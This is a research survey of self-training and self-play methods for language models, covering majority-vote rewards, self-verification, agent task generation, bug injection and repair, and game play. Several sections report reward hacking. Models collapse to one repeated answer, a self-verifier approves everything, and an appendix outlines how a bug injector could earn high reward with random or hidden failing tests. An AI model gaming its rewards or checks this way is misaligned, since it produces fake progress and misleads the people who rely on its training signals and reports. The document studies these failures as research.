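Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared majority-vote training with training on true answers in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used three sets of mathematics problems, and tested on three competitions outside the training data. With each training set, majority voting at its peak roughly doubled the base model's average score. With two of the sets, the peak roughly matched the best result from training on true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final score from training on true answers, and then collapsed. Training on the easier MATH problems also led to collapse after more than two passes through the data.

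The collapsed model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns a perfect reward because identical answers agree with each other even when they are wrong. The result is much worse than in the worked example, where sharpening each question separately would leave accuracy at 60%, because all the questions share one set of parameters and the model can learn a single answer for everything. The training reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the training curve would mistake the collapse for a large improvement.

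He et al. tested whether better settings would prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-generated rewards, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short answers. Ten tokens at 90% each give a product of 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003. The entropy rewards averaged over tokens, so the model could raise them by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.

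In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty on more models and subjects, with 1,024 training problems. Majority voting helped only models with extra pretraining in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. He and colleagues saw a slow decline instead, but they had tuned the settings for each reward separately and compared the rewards over a single pass through the data.

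Wrong labels alone can't explain these collapses. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Those labels stayed fixed, whereas a majority vote changes with the policy and can drift towards answers that are easy for the policy to repeat. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by using the untrained model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and did about as well as with a continually updated vote.

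The condition that confidence must match correctness has some direct support. He et al. ran majority-vote training on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families and recorded when the reward's accuracy fell below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, this took 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. But with so few models, other differences between the families could explain much of the pattern.

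Rahman and colleagues ran a better test by varying the earlier training of one model. The standard instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B did not improve with majority voting. They then trained the base version on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, after which majority voting brought modest gains. The gains were much larger when they trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before those problems. Training on the same problems without the reasoning didn't work. A model's earlier training therefore affects whether it can learn from its own votes. However, Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that led to the correct answer, so the earlier training still relied on an outside check.

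### The always-yes verifier

Dash and colleagues tested the checklist reward on Cohere's Command R7B model. Their prompts contained requirements such as length limits and forbidden words, like those in the IFEval benchmark. A program can check all of these requirements exactly, but in this experiment the reward came from the model's own verdicts. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

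The same parameters produce the responses and the verdicts, so an update can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making a "yes" verdict more likely. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. If the verifier outputs "yes" for every response, they all score 1, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The verdicts are also least reliable where they matter most, because a model may be overconfident about the kinds of response it tends to write.

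The proposed repair starts by collecting several verdicts on each item instead of one. It also adds two terms to the objective:

J = J_gen + λ_v·J_ver − λ_p·J_part,

where J_gen is the ordinary checklist objective. J_ver trains the model to give correct verdicts, using examples with known labels and recent responses on which its verdicts mostly agreed. J_part penalises "yes" verdicts on responses that did not pass the whole checklist. The weights λ_v and λ_p control the strength of the two terms.

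With the full repair, the IFEval score rose to 77.0%, about three points above the starting model. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show whether the repair would still work over 400 steps, the period over which the unrepaired version collapsed. The gain is also uncertain because IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of nearly two points, and because Dash and colleagues report the best of several learning rates for each setting. The 19-point fall is far too large for either problem to explain.

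Another of their experiments separates the verifier's leniency from its ability. They used a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, so that training could not make it more lenient. After 200 steps the score was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. With two larger OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, as verifiers, the score reached 82.4% and 84.0% in the same number of steps. Freezing the verifier apparently prevented the collapse, but the frozen copy didn't catch enough of the model's mistakes for training to improve it.

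### Do early stopping, a few labels or a separate verifier rescue the method?

Defenders of self-reward can accept all of this and still argue that collapse is avoidable, for example by stopping training at the peak. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with true answers, and used it to decide when to stop. This worked well because the score peaked at nearly the same step on every test. Early stopping needs few labels, but it only preserves the peak, which on DAPO was still well below the score from training with true answers.

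They got further by training on the easiest third of the problems, which they identified without labels by how often the model's answers agreed. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and its final score was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers. The result fits the sharpening account, since the majority answer is more likely to be right where agreement is high. R-Zero, by contrast, discards the questions with the most agreement. The easiest-third experiment, however, used a model specialised in mathematics, the type for which majority voting works best.

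Training on very small sets of problems is also stable. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more consistently did. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 questions of a competition test, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. The improvement over a majority vote from the untrained model was small, as expected from the worked example.

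More surprisingly, He and colleagues found that scores on other tests rose even after training on 32 problems where nearly every majority answer was wrong, so correct labels can't explain the gains. Other researchers have had similar results with random rewards.

Another option is to reward rare answers, so that the right one doesn't disappear. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that in a mathematical model of a single question, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order from most to least common. It can preserve a correct minority answer but can't make it the majority. They tested a bonus on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half. Ordinary majority-vote training raised pass@1 from 0.354 to 0.481. With the bonus, pass@1 reached 0.365, but pass@32 was 0.710, compared with 0.561 under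 ordinary training.

A separate reward model also picked the best of 32 answers to each problem. Its accuracy was 0.603 when the answers came from the model before self-training, 0.569 after self-training with the bonus, and 0.526 after self-training without it. On these problems, anyone with a decent outside judge would have gotten better results without the self-training.

A separate verifier helps if it can recognise good answers more reliably than the policy produces them. The frozen copy of Command R7B couldn't, but Motwani and colleagues had much more success with a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of stories, and the frozen copy compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the fraction of comparisons it wins. If every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is one half, so a lenient judge can't inflate it.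 The researchers add a new criterion every 100 steps and initially give it half the weight, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one criterion.

The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training against fixed criteria levelled off within a few hundred. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own judgement for much longer than the majority-vote experiments suggest. The task may explain the difference as much as the method does, since the model could already pick out better stories before training.

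The arithmetic puzzle Countdown is a simpler example. A player combines given numbers to reach a target, and finding a solution can take a lot of searching, but checking one takes a single calculation. He et al. trained models on Countdown, using the models' own verdicts on their solutions as the reward. The accuracy of the reward dipped after about 200 steps and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. However, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of the two verification prompts they tried. The instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to over 80%.

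For hard problems in mathematics and science, checking a solution may be almost as difficult as finding one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, had Qwen3-8B criticise and revise its own solutions over many rounds. The scores it gave them as verifier rose while their accuracy stagnated. They then used reference solutions to train a better verifier from the same model. One copy saw the reference solution and wrote feedback, and a second copy learned to give similar feedback without seeing it. On the hardest science questions, accuracy after revision was 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

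Wu and Raghunathan also trained the problem-solving model with this feedback available. In one variant, the model gave itself the feedback, and no reference solution was used at any stage. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, while more of the ordinary training did not improve it. The model's criticism of its own work was useful, but the reward still depended on whether the final answer matched the known one.

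## How does self-play train agents that use tools and act in environments?

Majority votes and confidence scores go wrong partly because they aren't checked against anything outside the model. An agent's work can often be checked against its environment. If the task is to cancel an order in a shop's database, a program can check afterwards whether the order's status has changed. Self-play for agents therefore relies mostly on checks that a computer can run. The hard part is getting a model to write tasks that are possible and checks that accept only the right outcome.

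### What changes when the model has to act

An agent's task depends on an environment whose state s_t is mostly hidden from the agent, whereas a mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. Each action changes the state and returns an observation, and the reward R(s_T, a_T) depends on the final state and the agent's final answer. The proposer has the same limited view. In the online-shop environment used in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), only lookup calls reveal what the order database contains. A proposer that has read only the tool documentation may ask for the return of order #W000001 when no such order exists.

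An impossible task mostly wastes computing time, since every attempt fails and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A check that is too lenient does more harm, because training reinforces whatever passes it. Checks for agent tasks are harder to write than answer keys. Many sequences of actions can lead to an acceptable result, the agent may alter files that the check relies on, and the environment has to return to the same starting state before each attempt. Tasks can also take dozens of steps, so a weak agent may never finish one, and a pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for partial progress.

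### Tasks that come with their own tests

In Self-Challenging Agents, the proposer tries out the tools before it writes anything. It then produces a task with four parts, all but the first in code:

- an instruction, for example to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, paying with a particular card
- a checking function, which queries the database to see whether the exchange went through
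- an example solution, which should pass the check
- three failure cases, such as exchanging the bottle for the wrong item, which should not pass

The system resets the database and runs all the code. If something goes wrong, it returns the error message to the proposer, which can revise the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, often failed to produce usable tasks. In the online shop, 47.7% of its drafts had a checking function that ran. In 9.5% of drafts, the example solution also passed, and in 5.2%, or about one in nineteen, the failure cases also failed as required.

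The failure cases are necessary because filtering on the example solution alone favors drafts with bad checks. Suppose 2% of drafts have a check that passes whatever the agent does. All of these drafts would survive the filter, and they would make up about a fifth of the 9.5% that remain. One of the researchers read 50 rollouts for each version of the filter and found this effect. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of attempts that passed without doing what the customer asked. With failure cases added, there were no such attempts, although none in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Many rollouts still failed because the task was faulty, typically because the instruction left out a detail, such as which of several recent orders to return.

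Human-written checks can be lenient too. Zhou and colleagues dropped 40% of the flight-booking tasks from their evaluation because an agent that did nothing passed them.

For training, the same 8B model attempted 800 of its own tasks in 12,000 rollouts, then learned to imitate the successful rollouts. The proposer stayed fixed, so the tasks did not adapt to the solver. The table gives single-attempt success rates on the benchmarks' own tasks. The middle column gives results for Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier method in which the model writes tasks from its first view of the environment and judges its own attempts.

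| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with tools | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Online shop | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Flight booking | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

The average nearly doubled, but over 60% of the gain comes from web browsing. The trained agent still failed on 87% of attempts in the shop and 96% in the booking service. PAE helped in the calculation environment, where the documentation reveals almost everything, but hardly helped elsewhere. This fits the idea that a proposer has to explore when much of the state is hidden, though the two methods also differ in how they check success.

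The number of tasks mattered more than the number of attempts at each. In the calculation environment, extra attempts at the same 200 tasks raised success on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the test. With 800 tasks, test scores rose steadily as attempts increased. Reinforcement learning with fresh rollouts raised the calculation score further, to 43.2, but one GRPO run's score suddenly fell to zero when its settings were not carefully tuned. Training on 800 tasks that the researchers developed from hand-written examples still worked better than training on 800 tasks the model generated.

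Much of what the agent learned was specific to each environment. It learned, for instance, that a hotel-booking tool doesn't accept arguments by position, and that it should ask for a customer's email and postcode before opening an account. A single model trained on all four environments averaged 23.0, slightly less than separate models trained on each one.

### Breaking and repairing real software

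Software repositories offer much more varied material than a small shop database, and many already contain tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one 32B model both to introduce bugs into repositories and to repair them. The model starts with only the source code and the installed software it depends on. It has to work out how to run the tests, and then submits five files:

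1. a script that runs a selection of tests
2. a list of the test files, which the system restores to their original versions before grading a repair
3. a parser that converts the test output into a pass or fail for each test
4. a patch that puts the bug into the code
5. a patch that weakens or deletes tests so that the bug goes unnoticed

Suppose the code calculates postage and has a special rule for empty parcels. The bug patch might delete the rule, and the weakening patch might delete the test that covers it. The solver receives the code with both changes in place. Instead of a description of the problem in English, it gets the weakening patch in reverse, which shows the deleted test being restored, and it has to make the code pass that test. The system also deletes the repository's history so that the solver can't look up the original code.

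Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs a series of consistency checks:

- The listed test files must exist and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
- The parser must read the results correctly, and a minimum number of tests must pass on the original code.
- The bug must change a minimum number of code files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- The weakening patch must hide some of those failures.
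- Every changed file must contribute to the bug. The system restores one file at a time, and at least one failing test must then pass.

The last check stops the injector from padding a simple bug with irrelevant changes. It also rules out realistic bugs whose symptoms disappear only when someone repairs two files together.

When a repair attempt fails, the system can add the faulty repair to the broken code and use the result as a new task. Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs, and they resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something else. The process stops after one round because further rounds would tend to repeat existing bugs.

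A solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, usually over eight attempts:

r_inject = −1 if the bug fails a consistency check; −α if s = 0 or s = 1; and 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise.

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8. The last column below shows the average reward when the solver's true chance of success on each of eight attempts equals the rate in the first column.

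| Solve rate | Reward if observed | Average reward if this is the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1/8 | 0.775 | 0.16 |
| 1/4 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3/4 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

For valid bugs, the formula equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. Valid bugs therefore rank in the same order under both, and with eight attempts the average reward again peaks at a success probability of about 0.26. The penalty affects only how a valid bug compares with an invalid one.

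### Did the self-made bugs teach more than human data?

The base model was Meta's Code World Model before reinforcement learning. Training took 150 steps on 512 GPUs, 448 of which only generated rollouts. The model's success rate rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks.

A comparison run used the same repositories and settings, but with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. Self-play scored higher than this run on both benchmarks throughout training. This result is more impressive than the gain over the base model, because the benchmarks describe problems in English and the self-play solver had practised only on test patches.

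Wei and colleagues estimate a paired standard error of about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the 10.4-point gain is much larger than noise would explain. The lead over human data is less certain than its consistency across checkpoints suggests, because checkpoints from one run aren't independent measurements. Self-play can also create many different bugs in one repository, so part of the lead may come from having more tasks rather than better ones.

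In ablations, Wei and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. The results raise doubts about how much the contest between injector and solver contributes. When the injector's reward depended only on whether the bug passed the consistency checks, and not on the solve rate, the system performed almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the solve rate, a single noisy number per bug, provides little information about what made the bug hard.

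Training the model only to repair bugs, using a fixed set of valid bugs from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than training it to both inject and repair them. Training only on bug injection made the model worse at solving issues. The advantage of self-play here seems to come more from a supply of new bugs written by the current model, and perhaps from practice at writing them, than from any pressure to make them difficult. Absolute Zero likewise kept most of its gain without a reward for the proposer.

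The instructions to the injector also mattered. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with instructions to undo past changes from the repository's history worked best. That history records mistakes that programmers made and fixed, so the best version of the system still drew on human work, though nobody had to label it.

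Some extensions failed. The model could not write usable issue descriptions in English. Its descriptions copied the test patches or made little sense, and eventually became nearly identical. Training on only 23 repositories that also appear in the benchmarks, using versions from before the test issues, gave no advantage over training on a larger set of other repositories. Longer training became unstable, and the model started to produce gibberish.

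### How an injector could win without teaching anything

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that an intelligent injector could collect its highest reward while the solver learned nothing. They contrast this with chess, where a program that gets better at winning also becomes a better opponent to learn from.

Most simply, the injector could write a test that ignores the code and passes at random about a quarter of the time, so that no repair could change the solve rate. The system could require tests to give the same result twice, but the injector could then derive the "random" result from the text of the submitted code, which differs between attempts. Requiring the original code to pass wouldn't help, since the injector could write the test to detect that code and always pass it. If the system barred the injector from writing or changing tests, the injector could hide the random failure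 in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver can't find it.

An injector could reach the same solve rate with a less deceptive strategy, by adjusting a single dimension of difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the proposer can always add digits. The injector could also chain tasks together and require the solver to complete all of them. If the solver completes a certain kind of task 70% of the time, its solve rate on a chain of four is 24%. Once it improves to 90%, a chain of thirteen brings the rate back to 25%. The tasks keep getting longer and the reward stays high, but the solver practises only one kind of task.

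These strategies are theoretical, and a model might not find them without some awareness of how its training works. Wei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-play of this kind should not be pushed to its limit, as it can be in chess. They recommend basing tasks on a large and varied body of real material and keeping the proposer close to its initial instructions. Their ablation also suggests that rewarding the solve rate adds almost nothing. If so, a system could drop that reward and remove much of the incentive to cheat.

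### Acting first and setting the task afterwards

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the difficulty of writing checks by having the proposer carry out the task itself. The proposer explores the environment, declares what it intends to do, and then does it. The system saves the resulting state, and a solver later succeeds if it reaches a matching state from the same starting point. The task must be possible because the proposer has already reached that state, and nobody has to write a checking function.

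The proposer also marks subtasks along the way, and the system saves the state at each one. In one example from a simulated household, the proposer takes a plate from a cabinet, cools it in the fridge, marks "Cool a plate" as a subtask, and returns the plate to the cabinet. The finished task is to cool a plate and put it in a cabinet. A solver that completes the task earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, its reward is the share of subtasks whose saved states it reached at any point.

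This partial credit matters most when success is rare. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, all sixteen attempts in a group fail with a probability of 85%, and the group would need 299 attempts to bring that probability below 5%. When attempts are marked only right or wrong, a group of failures provides no training signal because every attempt earns the same reward. If partial credit is given and 10% of failed attempts complete one subtask while the rest complete none, sixteen failed attempts have only a 19% chance of earning identical rewards.

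However, the scheme wrongly gives a failed attempt that reaches every subtask the same reward as a success. In the plate example, a solver could cool the plate, leave it on the floor, and still get the full reward.

For a valid task, the proposer's reward is

R = (1 − |2p̂ − 1|) + 0.3K + 0.3A,

where p̂ is the solve rate over eight attempts, K is the number of distinct subtasks and A is the number of different types of action the proposer used. The first term is R-Zero's difficulty reward and cannot exceed 1. The other two have no such limit. A task that no solver completes, with three subtasks and two types of action, earns 1.5, whereas one with an ideal solve rate, no subtasks and one type of action earns 1.3. The formula therefore pays directly for longer chains, which is one of the strategies that worried Wei and colleagues.

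The proposer doesn't seem to have exploited the subtask reward by adding irrelevant steps. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, the reward increased the share of the proposer's actions that contributed to the final task. The proposer's tasks became less varied during training, though more slowly than in a control run without the subtask reward. The number of different app functions per task fell from 5.9 to 5.2, and the share of tasks involving more than one app fell from 27% to 18%.

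### Explorer-Zero's results

The solver and proposer are separate copies of one model and take turns training. The experiments used AppWorld, ALFWorld (the text-based household) and ScienceWorld (a text-based simulation of simple science experiments). The table shows success rates on the benchmarks' own test tasks. Liu, Belli and colleagues used a version of R-Zero adapted to take the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the answer.

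| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

On AppWorld, self-play reached 59.67%, compared with 62.65% for training on the human-written tasks. The gap was wider in the other two environments, at 10.6 and 6.7 points. A 4B model scored 6.19 points higher on AppWorld with Explorer-Zero than with Self-Challenging. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios with several variants. The 30B agent completed every variant in only 39% of scenarios, so it often succeeded at one version of a task and failed at another.

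Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks gave the best results in every test, and beat training on human-written tasks alone by 13.6 points on ScienceWorld. This may be the most useful finding for developers who already have some human data. However, the combined agent had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks, so longer training could explain some or all of the gain.

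Liu, Belli and colleagues also compared simpler versions of their system. In one, the proposer wrote tasks without acting first, and a majority vote determined the answer. This version scored 29.5% on AppWorld and 4.8% on ScienceWorld, where the untrained model did better. Letting the proposer act first raised the scores to 45.8% and 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised them to 59.7% and 42.9%. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from partial credit. On AppWorld, the gain from subtasks was largest on the most complex tasks, where partial credit should help most.

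All of these agents were tested in the same environments they trained in. The test tasks were new but used the same apps, household objects and commands. An agent could do well on AppWorld by learning how its functions work, which is useful to anyone who wants an agent for those apps but is little evidence of how it would perform with unfamiliar ones.

Some knowledge of the tests also entered through the prompts. In the ScienceWorld prompt, the researchers told the proposer that every task concerns one main object and that its description should begin with an instruction to focus on that object. In the AppWorld prompt, they recommended tasks that span two apps. The researchers acknowledge that such prompts may make the self-written tasks unlike real ones. The prompts could also make the tasks more like the benchmark's. The description "without human-annotated training tasks" is accurate,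 but people still built the environments and described what a good task looks like.

The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state and whose states a program can compare. A simulator meets these requirements, but the live web and a real customer's bank account don't.

### Search agents

A search agent answers questions by looking through documents. Searching doesn't change the environment, so a program can't confirm success by comparing states, and the agent's answer is usually checked against a reference answer instead. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Search Self-Play, in which the proposer picks an answer from a prepared list and searches for evidence to write a question from. The answer is therefore known in advance, but the list limits what the tasks can cover. Dr. Zero doesn't use a list. Its proposer writes questions from whatever it finds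 and gets a higher reward when the solver's success rate indicates a suitable difficulty.

Tan and colleagues object that the success rate doesn't show whether a question needs several searches or a single awkward lookup. Proposers also tend to write questions that only appear to combine several documents. For example, a proposer may read five pages and then ask something that one of them answers by itself.

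In SearchMaster, the proposer has to build an explicit chain of facts across documents and base the question on the whole chain. A frozen copy of the starting model then rejects questions that it can answer without searching, along with those whose answers lack support. If some but not all of the solver's eight attempts succeed, the proposer's reward, before any penalty, is

r = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1),

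where h is the number of different search queries in the successful attempt that used the fewest. A question that one attempt solved with two queries earns 0.36, even if the other successful attempts took ten.

The agents still had the characteristic fault of reopening pages they had already read. Opening documents helps early in training, so the model does it more and more as training continues. SearchMaster subtracts from the reward when an agent opens more than 1.5 documents per search, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 2.5 documents per search.

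Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 9B model and from 51.3% to 62.5% for a 27B model. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose by 30.1 and 17.8 points, respectively, while the average gain on the other five was about 10 points at both sizes. Because the frozen model judges both the questions and the answers, these rewards rest on weaker evidence than a test suite or a saved state, and the judge cannot improve as the solver does.

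### Tool calling without tools

In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the proposer invents a user's request, a menu of tools, and the correct call. No tool runs. The solver's reward depends on how closely its call matches the proposer's in tool name and arguments. Programs check that the correct call uses a tool from the menu, supplies all the required arguments, and takes their values from the request. The solver's repeated answers also help filter out doubtful tasks.

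Tool-R0 raised a 1.5B Qwen model's reported average over five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.85 to 47.84. Training on the best of four human-curated datasets gave 46.06. However, the five scores listed for Tool-R0 average 47.29, which reduces its lead over that dataset to 1.2 points, most of it from one benchmark. The gain from Tool-R0 was much smaller for a 3B model, at 4.5 points, and small models stopped improving after about three iterations.

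The proposer's training mattered more here than in Self-play SWE-RL. Freezing the proposer lowered performance by 6.2 points, and removing its difficulty reward lowered it by 4.3, possibly because a repository already contains variety and realistic detail, while a proposer that invents its tools must generate both itself.

The largest loss, 17.4 points, came from using one set of parameters for both roles. Acikgoz and colleagues think that learning to write varied requests conflicts with learning to produce exact calls. They consider separate models essential for open-ended agent tasks, but Self-play SWE-RL and SearchMaster both improved with shared parameters. Injecting a bug and repairing one require many of the same skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and running its tests, so sharing parameters may do less harm there.

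Tool-R0's main weakness is that the solver's calls have no consequences. A call counts as correct if it matches the proposer's, and the solver never has to handle an error message or a database that differs from what it expected. Agent0, which applies self-play to mathematics problems, lets the model run Python code, but Acikgoz and colleagues point out that it covers only one kind of tool.

### Who uses these methods?

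Much of this research comes from companies. Researchers at Meta contributed to both Self-Challenging Agents and Self-play SWE-RL, Explorer-Zero comes from an internship at Qualcomm, and SearchMaster comes from the Chinese retailer JD. The experiments used models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and they don't establish how any company trains its largest commercial models. Wei and colleagues couldn't train for longer because of instability, which is one reason to be cautious about assuming that the method already works at that scale.

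## What does competing against copies of itself teach a model?

When two copies of a model play a language game against each other, they need no task proposer or answer key, and the opponent improves whenever the model does. The outcome is hard to fake, but it doesn't show how the model would do against other opponents.

### What theory promises

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value v, which satisfies

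max_π min_σ u(π, σ) = min_σ max_π u(π, σ) = v,

where π and σ are the players' strategies, which may involve chance, and u is the first player's average score. The first player can guarantee at least v, and the second can prevent anything higher. Strategies that achieve this form a Nash equilibrium. If the game treats both players alike, v is 0, so an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium.

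Simple self-play may not make a model better overall. Suppose each version of a rock-paper-scissors program learns the best reply to the version before it. If the first always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, yet the fourth is identical to the first.

Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, has the program reply to the average of all past play instead. If ties go to the move that beats the latest one, the program plays rock once, paper twice, and then scissors, rock and paper three times each. After these twelve rounds, it has played four rocks, five papers and three scissors. An opponent who knew these frequencies and always played scissors would gain only 1/12 of a point per game. After n rounds the best possible gain is 1/n, so the average approaches an even mix that nobody can exploit. The program's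 latest move is still just as predictable, though. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to training that keeps only the latest version.

The guarantee also fails when players share a score. Suppose one player sees a red or blue card and tells a partner which it is by sending 0 or 1. Two codes work equally well, and copies that train together will settle on one of them. If players from two training runs that settled on different codes are paired, they get every card wrong, although each had a perfect score with its own copies. Bargaining carries a similar risk, because both sides can gain from a deal and copies may share habits that strangers don't.

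### Learning to beat an earlier version

SPIN, an early method for language models, came from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). The current model p_t writes an answer y′ to a prompt x that already has a human answer y. The next version, p_θ, trains to minimise

ℓ( λ·log[p_θ(y|x)/p_t(y|x)] − λ·log[p_θ(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)] ), with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

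where λ sets the strength of the comparison. Training thus makes the human answer more likely and the previous version's answer less likely. The new version then writes the next batch of answers to beat.

Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human answers, nothing distinguishes the two and the average update is zero. SPIN can extract more from a fixed set of human answers, but its objective does not push the model beyond them.

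### From poker to mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, did without human answers and trained models on three text games:

- tic-tac-toe
- Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a deck of three and decides whether to bet, call or fold
- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade five goods that they value differently

One model plays both sides, with a prompt that states its role. It writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end, the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. This makes even the negotiation zero-sum, so a trade that benefits both players equally doesn't bring either closer to winning.

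The two seats are not equally good. By the end of training, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games, which corresponds to an average reward of about +0.25 in the first seat and −0.25 in the second. The system therefore keeps a running average b for each game and role, and subtracts it from the reward R to get the advantage A:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, A = R − b.

With these separate averages for each seat, a win from the first seat has an advantage of 0.75 and a win from the second has an advantage of 1.25. A single average across both seats would always be zero, because the two players' rewards cancel, so subtracting it would change nothing. Without separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

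The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. In the middle column, the models learned to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
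| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Three runs with Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same averages, so the 10-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the large gains all came from base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Llama and the DeepSeek model, which had already received further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B gained about one point, judging by its eight listed scores.

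The base models may have learned, in part, how to produce a valid answer. At the start of training, games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although a poker hand takes at least two moves and a win at tic-tac-toe at least five, so many games must have ended on an illegal or badly formatted move. Against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained Qwen3-4B won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and poker than a player that moved at random.

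### Did competition cause the gain?

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on poker against opponents that never changed. Self-play on poker alone raised the benchmark average from 34.0 to 43.4, but training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite left it at 33.4, training against a Mistral model lowered it to 29.6, and training against a random opponent collapsed. The gain evidently requires more than reinforcement learning on poker.

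However, the model trained against Gemini was still winning none of its games at step 16, and a player that always loses has almost nothing to learn from. In self-play, the players are evenly matched from the first game. A fair test of whether a changing opponent helps would need fixed opponents of suitable strength, perhaps a series of increasingly strong ones.

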